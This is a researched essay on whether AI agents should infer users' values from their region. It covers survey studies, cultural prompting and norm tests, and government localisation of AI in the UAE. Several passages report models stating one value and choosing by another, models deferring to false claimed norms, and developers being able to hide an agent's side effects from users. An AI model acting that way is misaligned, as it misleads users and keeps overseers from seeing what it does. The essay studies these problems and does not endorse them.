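Both studies nonetheless make it harder to blame the internet for everything a model does. A developer cannot easily rewrite the world's text, but it does choose the example answers and the people who rate them. Neither study shows that anybody intended the result. (Some developers and governments do set such defaults on purpose, but a comparison of base and finished models can't reveal a motive.)

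### Changing the language or naming a country

The language of a request usually gives an agent at least one clue about its user's region. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested how much that clue affects a model's answers. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether acts such as divorce, the death penalty and cheating on taxes are ever justifiable, using each country's own survey in its own languages.

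The model's answers varied with the language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The model condemned tax evasion and bribery almost everywhere, more strictly than people in most countries do. Its answers also differed less between Western and non-Western countries than the survey responses do. An agent that is fluent in Hausa may therefore still apply moral views from elsewhere.

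The effect of language on advice varies by model. When Jeripity Venkata named the user's country and compared English with the local language, the local language made Claude's advice about 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's about 0.14 points more individualist. It had no significant effect on GPT-5.4's advice.

Cultural prompting, which means instructing a model to answer or act as a person from a named country would, usually has a larger effect than switching languages. In Luther and Brown's study of DeepSeek and OpenAI models, switching from English to Chinese reduced the total gap from China by 15.2%, while keeping the questions in English and telling the models to answer as Chinese people reduced it by 29.8%.

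Cultural prompting works better for some countries than for others. *The American Ghost in the Machine* gives the total gap for all eight of its models before and after cultural prompting.

| Country named in the prompt | Change in the models' total gap from that country |
|---|---|
| India | 22.3% smaller |
| Japan | 19.1% smaller |
| China | 17.2% smaller |
| United States | 13.2% smaller |
| Iran | 3.5% larger |
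| France | 13.6% larger |

When the models were told to answer as French people, the answers from all of them, including Mistral Large, were closer to the United States than to France. Luther and Brown take this as a sign that the United States dominates how the models represent the West. Llama 3.1 did worst at answering as someone from a named country. Its answers moved away from that country in five cases out of six.

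In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) started with the plain instruction "You are a citizen of X" and used software to search for a version that would bring five open-weight models' answers closer to each country's survey results. The improved prompts matched the surveys better than the plain one in most of their tests.

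The software's target was a country's answers to ten survey questions, on subjects such as happiness, trust and national pride. A prompt that reproduces those answers may not improve how an agent chooses a carer. At best, it would also reproduce an average of the country's people, and the daughter may be far from that average.

### How reliable are the tests?

Survey tests rely on the assumptions that closeness to a culture is a property of the model, not a product of the test's design, and that it extends to questions outside the survey. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' answers changed with the wording and format of the questions, and they regard such evaluations as unreliable.

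Luther and Brown's two papers give opposite results on whether DeepSeek-V3 or DeepSeek-V3.1 is closer to the United States, although in both the models answered in English with no country named. In one paper, DeepSeek-V3.1 is 52 points from the United States and DeepSeek-V3 is 97. In the other, DeepSeek-V3.1 is 76 points away and DeepSeek-V3 is 69. The papers used different numbers of questionnaires and may have worded the questions differently. Each also set the constant C to centre its own results, so a model's score depends partly on which other models and prompts the study included.

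The scoring magnifies small changes in a model's answers. A half-point change in the average answer to one question in the individualism formula moves the score by 17.5 points. Luther and Brown count a model as strongly aligned with a country when its scores differ from the country's by less than 15 points on average. They also report that one or two questions account for most of the variation in each score, since the models gave similar answers to many of the others.

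Task-based tests have some of the same weaknesses. When Arunasalam's team changed the order of the options in multiple-choice tasks, the choices of all six models changed substantially. No order made any model choose as the people did, so order alone does not explain the mismatch. The effect of order also matters outside the tests, because real shops decide which option comes first.

Even a perfectly stable survey answer would not show what an agent does, because an agent can state the right value and then not act on it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues told agents that someone named Sarah valued tradition and asked them to pick a coffee shop. Some wrote that they would look for a family-owned or long-established café, but then filtered for places with more than four stars and took the first. Others, which were supposed to care about sustainability, wrote about the environment but chose the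 item with the bigger discount.

The reverse could happen too. An agent might give an individualist answer about duty to parents and still book no evening care for a father because it assumed his daughter would be there. To test for this, researchers would have to give an agent the daughter's request many times, change only her country and language, shuffle the care agencies, and count what it booked. Gebreegziabher and colleagues let agents act but never varied the user's country, while Jeripity Venkata did vary it but measured only advice.

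## Can a person's values be inferred from where they live?

An agent that has no information about the daughter except her country can guess that she thinks as most people there do. That guess is less reliable when people in the country differ widely from one another.

### How much does a country's average tell an agent?

Suppose everyone has a score for some value, such as tradition. Each person's score can be written as

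score = country average + personal deviation

Scores vary around the world partly because country averages differ and partly because people differ from their own country's average. Let r be the share of the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that lies between countries. An agent that guesses the world average for everyone will be wrong by some typical amount. If it guesses each person's country average instead, it multiplies that typical error by

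√(1 − r)

With r = 0.1, the error shrinks by only about 5%. The table gives the reduction for other values of r. The last column is for two people, one picked at random from each of two equally large countries whose scores follow bell curves of the same width.

| Share of variance between countries | Reduction in typical error | Chance that the person from the more traditional country is the more traditional of the two |
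|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 58% |
| 10% | 5% | 68% |
| 12% | 6% | 70% |
| 30% | 16% | 82% |
| 50% | 29% | 92% |

A person's country is a weak guide to their basic values. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, cite earlier research in which country explained on average only 2% to 12% of the variance in these values. People in more than 50 countries also rank the values similarly, with caring for others near the top and power and tradition at the bottom. Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz compared 67 countries in 2011 and found small differences between countries and little consensus within them, according to Van Hoy, Rzeszutek and colleagues (2022) in *Burnout among psychotherapists*.

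These figures probably slightly understate the share of variation in values that lies between countries. People answer questionnaires carelessly or inconsistently, and this noise counts as variation within countries. If a third of the total variance were noise, a measured share of 10% would mean a true share of 15%, and knowing a person's country would cut the error in estimating their values by 8% instead of 5%.

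Van Hoy's team also measured the values of 2,915 psychotherapists in 12 European countries. The therapists' own values were related to their burnout, but the average values of therapists in their country had no significant effect on it. Twelve countries are too few to rule out such an effect, though one would expect this result if country averages are poor predictors of an individual's values.

Countries differ more on some subjects than on others. *A New Way to Look at the Data* compared people by gender, age, education, income, religion and country on 22 measures. On average, the answers of any two groups overlapped by 93%, and the typical gap between them was equivalent to half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Answers overlapped less between countries than between other kinds of group, and least on moral attitudes to personal and sexual issues. An agent that guesses from the daughter's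 country will therefore be more accurate about her views on marriage than about how ambitious she is.

The formula also wrongly assumes that people disagree equally in every country. *Worldwide divergence of values* found that disagreement seems to be rising within some countries and falling within others. A country's average is a less reliable guide to a person's values where people disagree more, so an agent also needs to know how much values vary within the country.

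### Shared values, different customs

Hanel and colleagues suggest that people in different countries hold similar values but connect them with different behaviour, which could explain why life differs so much between countries when values differ so little. They cite research showing that Turkish people value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less strongly. In most European countries, people who care more about equality in general also tend to care more about gender equality, but in Turkey the relationship is slightly negative.

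Hanel's team asked 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales to describe situations in which particular values mattered. A British participant asked about protecting the environment, for example, might write only "recycling". The behaviour people mentioned differed between the countries, but it also varied a lot within each. In a second study, participants could match behaviour to the right value even when only people in another country had thought to mention it.

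The distinction matters for an agent because the agent acts on behaviour. Suppose that 90% of people in one country take in an ageing parent and 10% do in another of the same size. Country would explain 64% of the variance in this custom, and an agent that guessed that each user followed the local majority would be right nine times in ten. If the figures were 60% and 40%, country would explain 4% of the variance, and the agent would be right six times in ten. In either case, people in the two countries could value family equally.

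Where someone lives can be good evidence of the customs around them but poor evidence of what they value. People may follow the same custom for different reasons. One daughter takes her father in out of devotion, another because the neighbours would gossip if she didn't, and a third because she can't afford a carer. If an agent records "values family" for all three, it will serve only the first well in the next decision.

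An agent that gives users a questionnaire about abstract values, rather than relying on where they live, can still misjudge their priorities in a concrete situation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants completed value questionnaires and explained which values should take priority in concrete situations, such as family matters. Their questionnaire scores only weakly predicted these priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. Participants also sometimes reached similar answers from different priorities.

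### When a preference conflicts with a local norm

An agent might know both the regional norm and what its user wants, and have to choose between them. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces a test of this choice called PACT. Each scenario has an "actor", who must decide what to do, and a "receiver", whose country the norm comes from. In one, a visitor from Niger can tip 15% to 20% in an American restaurant or round the bill to the nearest dollar. In another, a guest in Ethiopia can eat from the shared dish or ask for a separate portion.

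The norms came from two existing collections, one covering 75 countries and the other 149. The researchers had GPT-4o write a preference that conflicted with each norm, and four annotators found 96% of a sample plausible. Depending on the version, the actor, the receiver or both wanted to depart from the norm. The model had to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

Mistral almost always followed the norm, even when both people wanted to ignore it. DeepSeek and Qwen usually followed it too. Llama allowed the preference most often, followed by GPT-5.4-mini, and both allowed it more often when the receiver also wanted it. OLMo was in between. Post-training had made Llama much more likely to allow preferences and Qwen slightly more likely, but had moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norm.

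Models were most willing to set a norm aside for preferences about taste, style or identity, followed by health and diet, and least willing for comfort, habit or convenience. If this carried over to elder care, models might defer more often to a daughter who said that living with her father would go against who she is than to one who said it would be inconvenient.

Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. The models allowed preferences more often in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings, and followed norms more often in most of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. They were also stricter when the actor and receiver came from the same country than when the actor was a foreigner. This is reasonable as etiquette, since hosts forgive visitors who don't know the rules, but a woman who rejects a custom of her own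 country would get less latitude than a foreigner who has never heard of it.

These results come from fairly small models (the five open ones have at most 8 billion parameters), although Borah and colleagues found the same general pattern in larger ones. The models also had to choose between two options, which ruled out what a tactful person would often do, such as asking the host for a separate plate and explaining why.

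### People disagree most about their own country

Borah's team gave 63 similar scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants said what they would do in the actor's place and what would be socially appropriate.

The country where a scenario was set predicted participants' answers better than the country they came from. People evidently adjust to where they are. An Indian and a Briton at the same dinner in Brazil may behave more alike than they would in their home countries. A record of what someone does in one place may therefore not show what they would choose in another.

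Participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country. The researchers link this to older findings that people notice more variety in their own group than in others. Outsiders may know a country's rules without knowing, as long-time residents do, which ones people bend. An agent that learned about a region mainly from outsiders could therefore be more confident about it than the people who live there.

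The participants' own choices also differed slightly from what they considered appropriate. Brazilians and Indians allowed preferences more often for themselves than they thought society would, while Americans and South Africans allowed them less often. Asking people only what is appropriate would therefore give a slightly inaccurate picture of what they want to do in all these countries.

Models could often pick the majority's answer without reflecting how divided people were. If 55% of people would follow a norm, a model that always follows it matches the majority but doesn't reflect the nearly even split. The researchers tested whether models could identify the scenarios that divided people by giving them different personas and measuring how much their answers varied. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the variation among people, the best model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 0.24. An agent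 this poor at recognising contested customs will not be able to identify when it should ask the user.

Describing the participant to the model, including country, age and gender, did not reliably reduce its error. The share of DeepSeek's answers that allowed the preference was off by an average of 9.2 percentage points without a description and 12.8 with one. The average error fell from 27.8 to 21.7 points for OLMo and from 18.8 to 14.6 for Qwen. It rose slightly for Llama and GPT, and barely changed for Mistral.

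In this part of the study, Llama followed the norm more often than people did, while Mistral's rate was among the closest to people's. The two models' order was reversed in the main test, so it seems to depend on how the researchers put the question or which scenarios they used. We should therefore be cautious about labelling any of these models as respectful of norms or of preferences.

### What changes when the model knows the country

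*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' advice follows a country's norms when, unlike in PACT, the models aren't told what the norms are. The study used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to turn the Cultural Atlas, a set of country profiles, into 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the norm is for the host to put it aside and open it later. Three open models wrote free-form advice, and two other models judged whether it matched the documented norm.

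| What the prompt contained | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the situation | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| The country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| The norm | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
| The country and the norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| The country and a false norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

With only the situation to go on, the models' advice matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Arif's team also measured how far naming each country moved the models' internal state, and the United States moved it least in all three. That suggests that when nobody names a country, the models behave roughly as if they were in America. (Surveys of model defaults give a more mixed picture.)

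Some of the norms contradicted what a model would have advised on its own. When such a norm came from outside the five English-speaking countries, the models followed it in only 61% to 67% of cases if the prompt stated the norm without naming the country, and in 88% to 92% if the prompt also named the country.

This could be a problem for a user whose wishes differ from the model's default. Suppose she tells the agent planning her party that she doesn't want presents opened in front of the giver. If she adds that she lives in Indonesia, the agent will probably follow her wish. If she is a Canadian who finds the ritual embarrassing, she can't point to a local custom, and the agent may go back to its default. The agent should give her wish the same weight in both cases.

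The experiment doesn't quite show that this would happen, because its prompts described what people generally do. A model may be more likely to follow a user's own preference, such as "I don't want to open presents in front of people", than a claim about custom. But agents often receive preferences less directly, such as through a profile note like "family keeps gifts for later". A developer could test whether adding a country to the profile changes how well the agent follows such a note.

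### False claims about a region

In the last row of the table, the prompt named the country and stated the opposite of its norm, for example that Indonesians open presents immediately. The models usually followed the false statement, even in cases where they had given the right advice from the country's name alone. When the researchers blocked the false sentence inside Llama and Gemma, the models gave the right answer again in 89% and 86% of those cases, respectively. The models still contained the right information but didn't use it to check the claim.

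Two of the models gave the right advice less often when the false norm came with the country's name than when it appeared alone. Llama's rate fell from 28.4% to 17.9% and Gemma's from 25.7% to 17.1%, while Qwen's hardly changed. The researchers think naming the country makes the claim more credible.

The source of the claim had an even larger effect. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, each model gave the right advice in at most 7.5% of cases. When the user expressed doubt about it, the rates rose to 43.2% for Llama, 59.5% for Gemma and 91.0% for Qwen.

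An agent that looks up a region's customs online will find many guides that describe them confidently. Suppose a woman asks an agent to arrange care for her father, and it reads that daughters in her region always take in their fathers. The agent may believe that page over better information it already has. She could correct it with a single sceptical remark, but only if the agent shows her the claim before it books the care.

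Arif and colleagues tried to fix this with more training. Training the models to give better advice based on the country's name made them even more likely to accept false norms, and Llama then resisted them in only 5.7% of cases. When the training included false norms with corrections, resistance rose to between 85% and 93%, even for countries that weren't in the training data. However, the models then followed true norms 5 to 7 percentage points less often than before the extra training.

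The retrained models also became less willing to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario. Arif's team warn that such a model could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. This may be the worse mistake for a personal agent, because a user who is wrong about Indonesia in general may still be right about her own family, who are the party guests.

### Names, languages and locations

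Users often don't say where they are from, so an agent may infer it from a name, a language or a phone's location. Each inference adds another chance of error. Suppose the country inferred from a name is right 70% of the time and is no better than a random guess otherwise. The name then explains only 0.7², or 49%, as much of the variance in a value as the user's actual country does. If country explains 10% of the variance, the name explains 4.9% and cuts the typical error in predicting that value by about 2.5%.

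A user's name, language and location also indicate different things. A name may come from a grandparent or a husband. A language may be spoken in twenty countries, and a person may write in English because the agent works better in it. A location shows which customs apply nearby, but the person may be on holiday. If a user named Ayşe writes in German from Berlin, her name might suggest the average values of people in Turkey, while her language and location might suggest those of people in Germany. An agent can sensibly use her location to work out when shops are open or how much to tip, but none of the three is a good basis for deciding how much say her parents should have in her life.

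Models may also respond poorly to these clues. In Jeripity Venkata's study, the local language moved Claude's and Gemini's advice in opposite directions. If the language did reveal something about the user's values, at least one of the models moved the wrong way. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* reports that models can work out a user's culture and still not use it.

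Models that used people's names to guess where they were from might treat them unequally. PACT didn't test this, because it stated each person's country. If a model took a woman's foreign-sounding name to mean that she was a foreigner, it might excuse her from local customs more readily than it would excuse her neighbour, even though both had lived on the same street all their lives. It might also wrongly assume that she keeps the customs of a country she has never visited.

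### How a majority becomes a stereotype

Some methods for fitting models to a culture assume that everyone in it agrees. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, had models derive the norms of 18 countries from the World Values Survey, and counted the most common answer in each country as the correct one. This does little harm on a question like the importance of family in the United States, where about 89% of respondents said it was very important. But if 40% of people choose one answer and the other 60% split among three others, the method counts most people's answers as wrong.

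The text of the norms shows that summarising can also leave out dissenters. One set, on religion in the United States, began with statements about "the majority of Americans" and "a significant portion of the population", and mentioned the country's diverse spiritual practices. The model then summarised these as a norm that "Americans hold and express core religious beliefs", which omits the people who don't. An agent that read only the summary would have no reason to ask an American whether she wanted a religious funeral for her father.

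Wang's team also tried giving the model all the survey answers in order of popularity instead of only the most popular one. The largest of their three models scored 65.94 out of 100 this way, compared with 68.24 when given only the most popular answer and 65.55 when given no norms. The team suggests that the extra answers acted as noise. Another explanation is that the test rewards only the majority's answer, so a model gets no credit for knowing about the minority.

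Asking a model to play many people from one country doesn't reproduce the variety in their values. Yao and colleagues found that cultural prompting brought models closer to their participants' values overall, but the simulated people were more alike than the real ones and resembled some subgroups much more than others. A developer who tested an agent on simulated users might wrongly conclude that it suited almost everybody in a region, because the people it didn't suit were missing from the test.

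Yao's team want a model to match the whole distribution of judgements in a community. This is a better target than the majority answer for a model that describes a culture. But an agent acting for one person still has to find out which group its user is in.

### When region is a reasonable first guess

The best argument for using region is that an agent that ignores it isn't neutral. In Arif's experiment, models that weren't told the user's country gave advice that best fitted English-speaking countries, so someone in Indonesia would get roughly American advice rather than a guess at Indonesian values. Naming the country improved the match with local norms by 14.5 to 22.8 points, and the user only had to say where she lived.

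Yao and colleagues add that individual preferences can't determine what is appropriate when other people are involved. The daughter may not care about formal greetings, but her father's doctor might, and her father could lose an appointment if her email offends the doctor. The agent needs to know the regional norm even if its user rejects it, because the norm predicts how the doctor will react. Yao's team also point out that learning each person's values takes a lot of data, and a new user has supplied none.

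This evidence for the importance of culture comes from favourable cases. Participants kept only situations they rated as culturally important, distinctive and realistic, so the dataset leaves out the many errands in which culture hardly matters.

Region also works well in combination with something personal. For about 3,500 of the scenarios, Arif's team could tell the model which value was relevant, such as avoiding offence. Adding the value to the country raised the match with local norms by another 8 to 13 points, because the model then had information about both what people there do and which part of the situation to attend to.

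The first guess should lose influence quickly once the agent has evidence about the person. Set the total variance of a value to 1, and suppose that each choice a user makes reveals her score plus some random noise with variance σ². After n choices, the best estimate is

w × (average of her choices) + (1 − w) × (country average), where w = n(1 − r) / (n(1 − r) + σ²)

The weight w on her own choices rises towards 1 as they accumulate. In the table, country is assumed to explain 10% of the variance in the value. The noise is assumed to have twice the variance of the value itself, so each choice is a rather poor clue to what she values.

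| What the agent knows | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|
| Her country | 5% |
| One choice | 18% |
| One choice and her country | 21% |
| Five choices | 47% |
| Five choices and her country | 47% |

A single choice reveals more about her values than her country does, and after five choices the country adds less than one percentage point. One choice would be less informative than the country only if the variance of its noise were more than nine times the variance of the value. Some clues are that noisy, such as a post she scrolled past. The formula also assumes that the errors in her choices are independent, so it would overstate how much they reveal if she bought five cheap things in a month when she was short of money, or picked from lists the agent had already tilted towards the regional norm.

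A user's explicit instruction comes first, and the agent shouldn't average it with anything else. The agent can use the user's region to help fill in details the instruction leaves open, such as whether local carers work on public holidays. It should also label any regional guess as a guess in the user's profile, so that it doesn't later mistake the guess for something the user said.

When a user has said nothing about her preference and the agent has no record of it, a simple rule is to ask whenever the probability of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the burden of the question. Suppose the burden of a question is 1, and 80% of people in her region share a norm. If the agent is choosing the greeting in an email, where a mistake does a harm of 2, the expected harm of following the norm is 0.4, so the agent should go ahead. If it is deciding whether to move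 her father out of his flat, where a mistake might do a harm of 100, the expected harm is 20, so it should ask. Even if 98% of the region shared the norm, the expected harm would be 2, and the agent should still ask.

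## How do governments and companies build regional norms into AI systems?

An agent that has guessed at a regional norm can drop the guess when the user corrects it. But if a company or government deliberately built the norm in, the user's correction may have no effect, because the agent's instructions can give someone else the final say.

OpenAI's localisation policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), argues that AI has to speak local languages, respect local laws, and reflect cultural norms and values to be useful locally. Some governments also want AI systems to repeat their political line. A single product can combine all four kinds of adaptation, so it helps to distinguish them.

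| What localisation changes | What the daughter might see | Who can judge whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The agent writes to carers in her father's dialect | Anyone who speaks it |
| Compliance with law | It refuses to hire a carer who has no work permit | Courts and lawyers |
| Social custom | It suggests her spare room before it suggests paid care | Nobody in particular, since neighbours may disagree |
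| Political line | It describes the closure of public care homes as a success | The government, which wrote the line |

The categories overlap because a state can turn a custom or a political line into law. Singapore, for example, lets elderly parents who can't support themselves claim maintenance from their children. Other states ban criticism of their rulers. Once such a law exists, a company can describe following the custom or political line as legal compliance, which may be subject to more lenient company policies.

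### Where a developer can put a norm

A developer can start with the training data. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Votee AI, a Hong Kong company, trained a model to work in Cantonese for about $250,000. The model was cheap because it is modest. The leading American companies spend tens of billions of dollars, and few countries could afford to build a rival from scratch.

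Most localisation therefore relies on post-training an existing model. In a common version, the developer scores the model's answers and also penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour. For any two answers, A and B, the ideal result of that training is

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

where r is an answer's score and β sets how heavily drifting counts. Suppose a model that has to recommend care for an ageing parent picks the family home 30% of the time and home help 70% of the time. If raters in one region score the family home a single point higher, and β is 0.5, the odds rise about sevenfold. The model then recommends the family home 76% of the time. Real training only approximates this formula, but it shows how a modest leaning among raters can become a strong one in the model.

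Hidden instructions take even less work. The software puts a block of text before the user's request, and the developer can rewrite that text in an afternoon. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come only from the document, and nobody can override them. Below them are OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then users' requests. Guidelines come last, and context alone is enough to override them.

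The ranking can let a regional norm override a user's request. Suppose a care service tells its agent to offer paid care only when no relative is available. If the daughter asks for home help, the developer's instruction outranks her request. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not be aware of developer messages, so she might notice only that the agent keeps asking about her spare room, and not know about the instruction behind the questions.

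A filter is a separate program that checks a request or a reply and blocks anything on a forbidden topic. Filters work fairly well on political speech but have little effect on an agent's choices. For example, a filter that removes criticism of the health minister does not change the order in which an agent lists care agencies.

Finally, a developer can restrict what the agent may do, for example by setting a spending limit, requiring an official's approval, or letting it book only carers on a state register. An agent limited to that register applies the state's standard for a suitable carer, regardless of how its model would answer an opinion questionnaire.

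### The case for local models

Governments want their own AI for several reasons. Gordon finds that European governments mainly want to keep personal data within their borders, while those in the Middle East and much of Asia hope to build an industry. Governments of smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier could cut off their access. Votee's founder, Pak-Sun Ting, told Gordon that nobody wants to depend for AI on a company that "can turn it off".

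Language is probably the strongest reason. Hong Kong's schools, hospitals and police use Cantonese, and Ting considers AI that can't handle it close to useless there. Cantonese and Korean each have about 80 million speakers, and Indonesian has more than 200 million, but developers have far less text in these languages than in English or Mandarin.

OpenAI compares AI to electricity as national infrastructure, and reports that governments want systems they can help build, not just a translated American product. It is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. This can help students whose examiners expect a proof to be set out in a particular way.

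Fairness is also an argument for local adaptation. Arif's team found that without such adaptation, models' advice tends to fit English-speaking countries best. A government that asks for models to follow local customs may only be asking for what Americans already get, which is advice that fits their own country.

These are good arguments for local data centres, better Cantonese and the freedom to change suppliers. But a state could have everything on Gordon's list and still use a chatbot that describes government policy as critically as a foreign newspaper would.

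### ChatGPT for the Emirati government

The clearest reported case of a government seeking more than this comes from the United Arab Emirates. On 6 February 2026, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate, on a ChatGPT for the country (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). People familiar with the project expected this version to accommodate the local language, political outlook and limits on speech. OpenAI officials told Semafor that it was for the government's own use.

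An anonymous source who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This single account doesn't show that OpenAI agreed, and the parties were still working out the details. But G42 does have close ties to the monarchy, since its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser.

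OpenAI also had commercial reasons to keep its partner happy. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, had bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti thought the Emirates might be crucial to OpenAI's effort to raise another $50 billion.

OpenAI planned to use post-training rather than retrain the underlying model, which would cost too much. According to a person who knew the technique, the company can tune a model to a dialect with small adjustments that make better use of the samples already in its training data. Nobody described how OpenAI would add a political outlook, if it did. The same kind of training could do it, but a hidden instruction would be simpler.

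The government version was to exist alongside the global one. OpenAI had already announced in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the Emirates would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. Residents would use the ordinary ChatGPT, except that it would restrict content that Emirati law prohibits and tell them when it did. In Albergotti's hypothetical example, a country bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, and ChatGPT might tell someone who asks about gay rights that the request breaks local law.

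He also expects governments to find AI harder to control than social media. A model can answer the same question differently each time, users can sometimes get around its restrictions by rewording their prompts, and anyone who dislikes the official chatbot may soon be able to run a free one on a phone. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot that people use out of curiosity, but less so for an agent that handles permits, because a resident who needs a permit can't apply to a different government.

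### Which of OpenAI's promises would apply?

OpenAI published its localisation policy on the same day as Semafor's report. The first of the policy's two tiers covers every deployment, explicitly including those under OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments. OpenAI will not let its models enable severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance, or be used for manipulation, large-scale exclusion, or eroding people's participation in civic life.

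The second tier covers products OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation can alter the language or tone of their answers but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, each affected response must state what type of information is missing and why. The same applies to anything ChatGPT adds.

A version for the Emirati government probably falls outside the second tier. The *Model Spec* in force at the time encouraged, but did not require, developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer principles. A ministry that gives the chatbot to its staff looks like such an organisation, and one that builds a public service on OpenAI's models would be a developer. The consumer promises would apply if OpenAI offered the Emirati version to the public under its own name,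 but its officials did not describe such an offering.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products. Elsewhere, objectivity is a default that an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI reasons that an explicit instruction keeps the change transparent. That is true when users give the instruction themselves, but if a ministry gives it in a message its users can't see, only the ministry can see the change.

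The first tier would still apply, though it is hard to say how much it would prevent. A tool that helps civil servants draft speeches in line with government policy does roughly what a press office does. If the same tool answered the public's questions about an arrested journalist and presented the official account as settled fact, it would come much closer to manipulation. Someone at OpenAI would have to decide the cases that fall between these two.

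In response to worries about customised versions, OpenAI says that people can always use the consumer product instead. An official could check the government chatbot's answers against ChatGPT on her own phone, but she would have to suspect a problem first. Where the law restricts a subject, the consumer version would give her a notice instead of the missing information.

### The Model Spec of October 2026

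OpenAI replaced its *Model Spec* with a new version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement in situations that the models' instructions don't cover. The new version has a section on how models should follow social norms, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), and most of its rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

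In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds the red-line principles unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. The consumer commitments were under the same heading as the universal ones, so both tiers and the gap between them appear to remain.

OpenAI's new text puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" as a reason for root-level rules, which nobody can override. Mowshowitz thinks this shift is a mistake, although he thinks most of the key elements remain. In a country that bans criticism of its rulers, the effect of the shift would depend on which laws OpenAI treats as applicable.

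OpenAI also moved its rule about controlling and communicating the side effects of actions from root level to user level, so developers and users can explicitly override it. The change may make little practical difference, but it concerns agents more than chatbots. A government that built an agent on OpenAI's models would now have more room under OpenAI's rules to tell it not to report a side effect, such as a notification sent to another ministry.

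OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the document, according to The Next Web. Even a promise that clearly applied to the Emirati version would only state what OpenAI intends, so someone would still have to test whether the model follows it.

There seems to have been no public news of the Emirati version's release. The state news agency's account of OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Abu Dhabi, published in Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), doesn't mention it. The project may have ended, changed its name, or gone into use without an announcement.

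### Agents in the Emirati government

The UAE has adopted a much larger plan for agents. In April 2026, its prime minister announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to agents within two years. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the plan is meant to allow "autonomous execution and decision-making". It will proceed in phases, with continuous assessment of the results.

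The government will also judge ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the new system. That gives them a reason to approve agents whose decisions nobody has examined closely. A minister who spends a year testing whether an agent treats single mothers fairly may look slow compared with one who skips the tests.

On 25 November, the Cabinet approved a strategy for the plan and a shared platform called FedAI, where federal bodies can get AI models and tools. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that 17 Emirati and foreign partners have joined. The strategy aims to train 80,000 federal employees, halve the time government operations take, and run at least 90% of the agents on secure government infrastructure. The Cabinet has also approved Mira, an assistant for government services that is due in March 2027.

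The emirate of Abu Dhabi is separately investing $3.5 billion in a government that anticipates residents' needs and handles routine tasks automatically, according to *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026). In February, the emirate's Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced that it would develop AI for procurement and staffing with Inception, a G42 company.

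OpenAI has a clearer role in Abu Dhabi's project than in the federal plan. In November, the company and the emirate began translating some of the emirate's policies and regulations into a form that software can apply. AI then helps officials check whether applications for permits, certificates and the like meet the rules. The National's *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026) reports that the deal is meant to cut waits from days to minutes. The first pilot, already running, checks food imports.

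None of these reports connects the localised ChatGPT to FedAI, Mira or the food pilot. The pilot runs on OpenAI's technology in Emirati data centres, but an ordinary model could check food shipments, and a political outlook would be of little use for that task.

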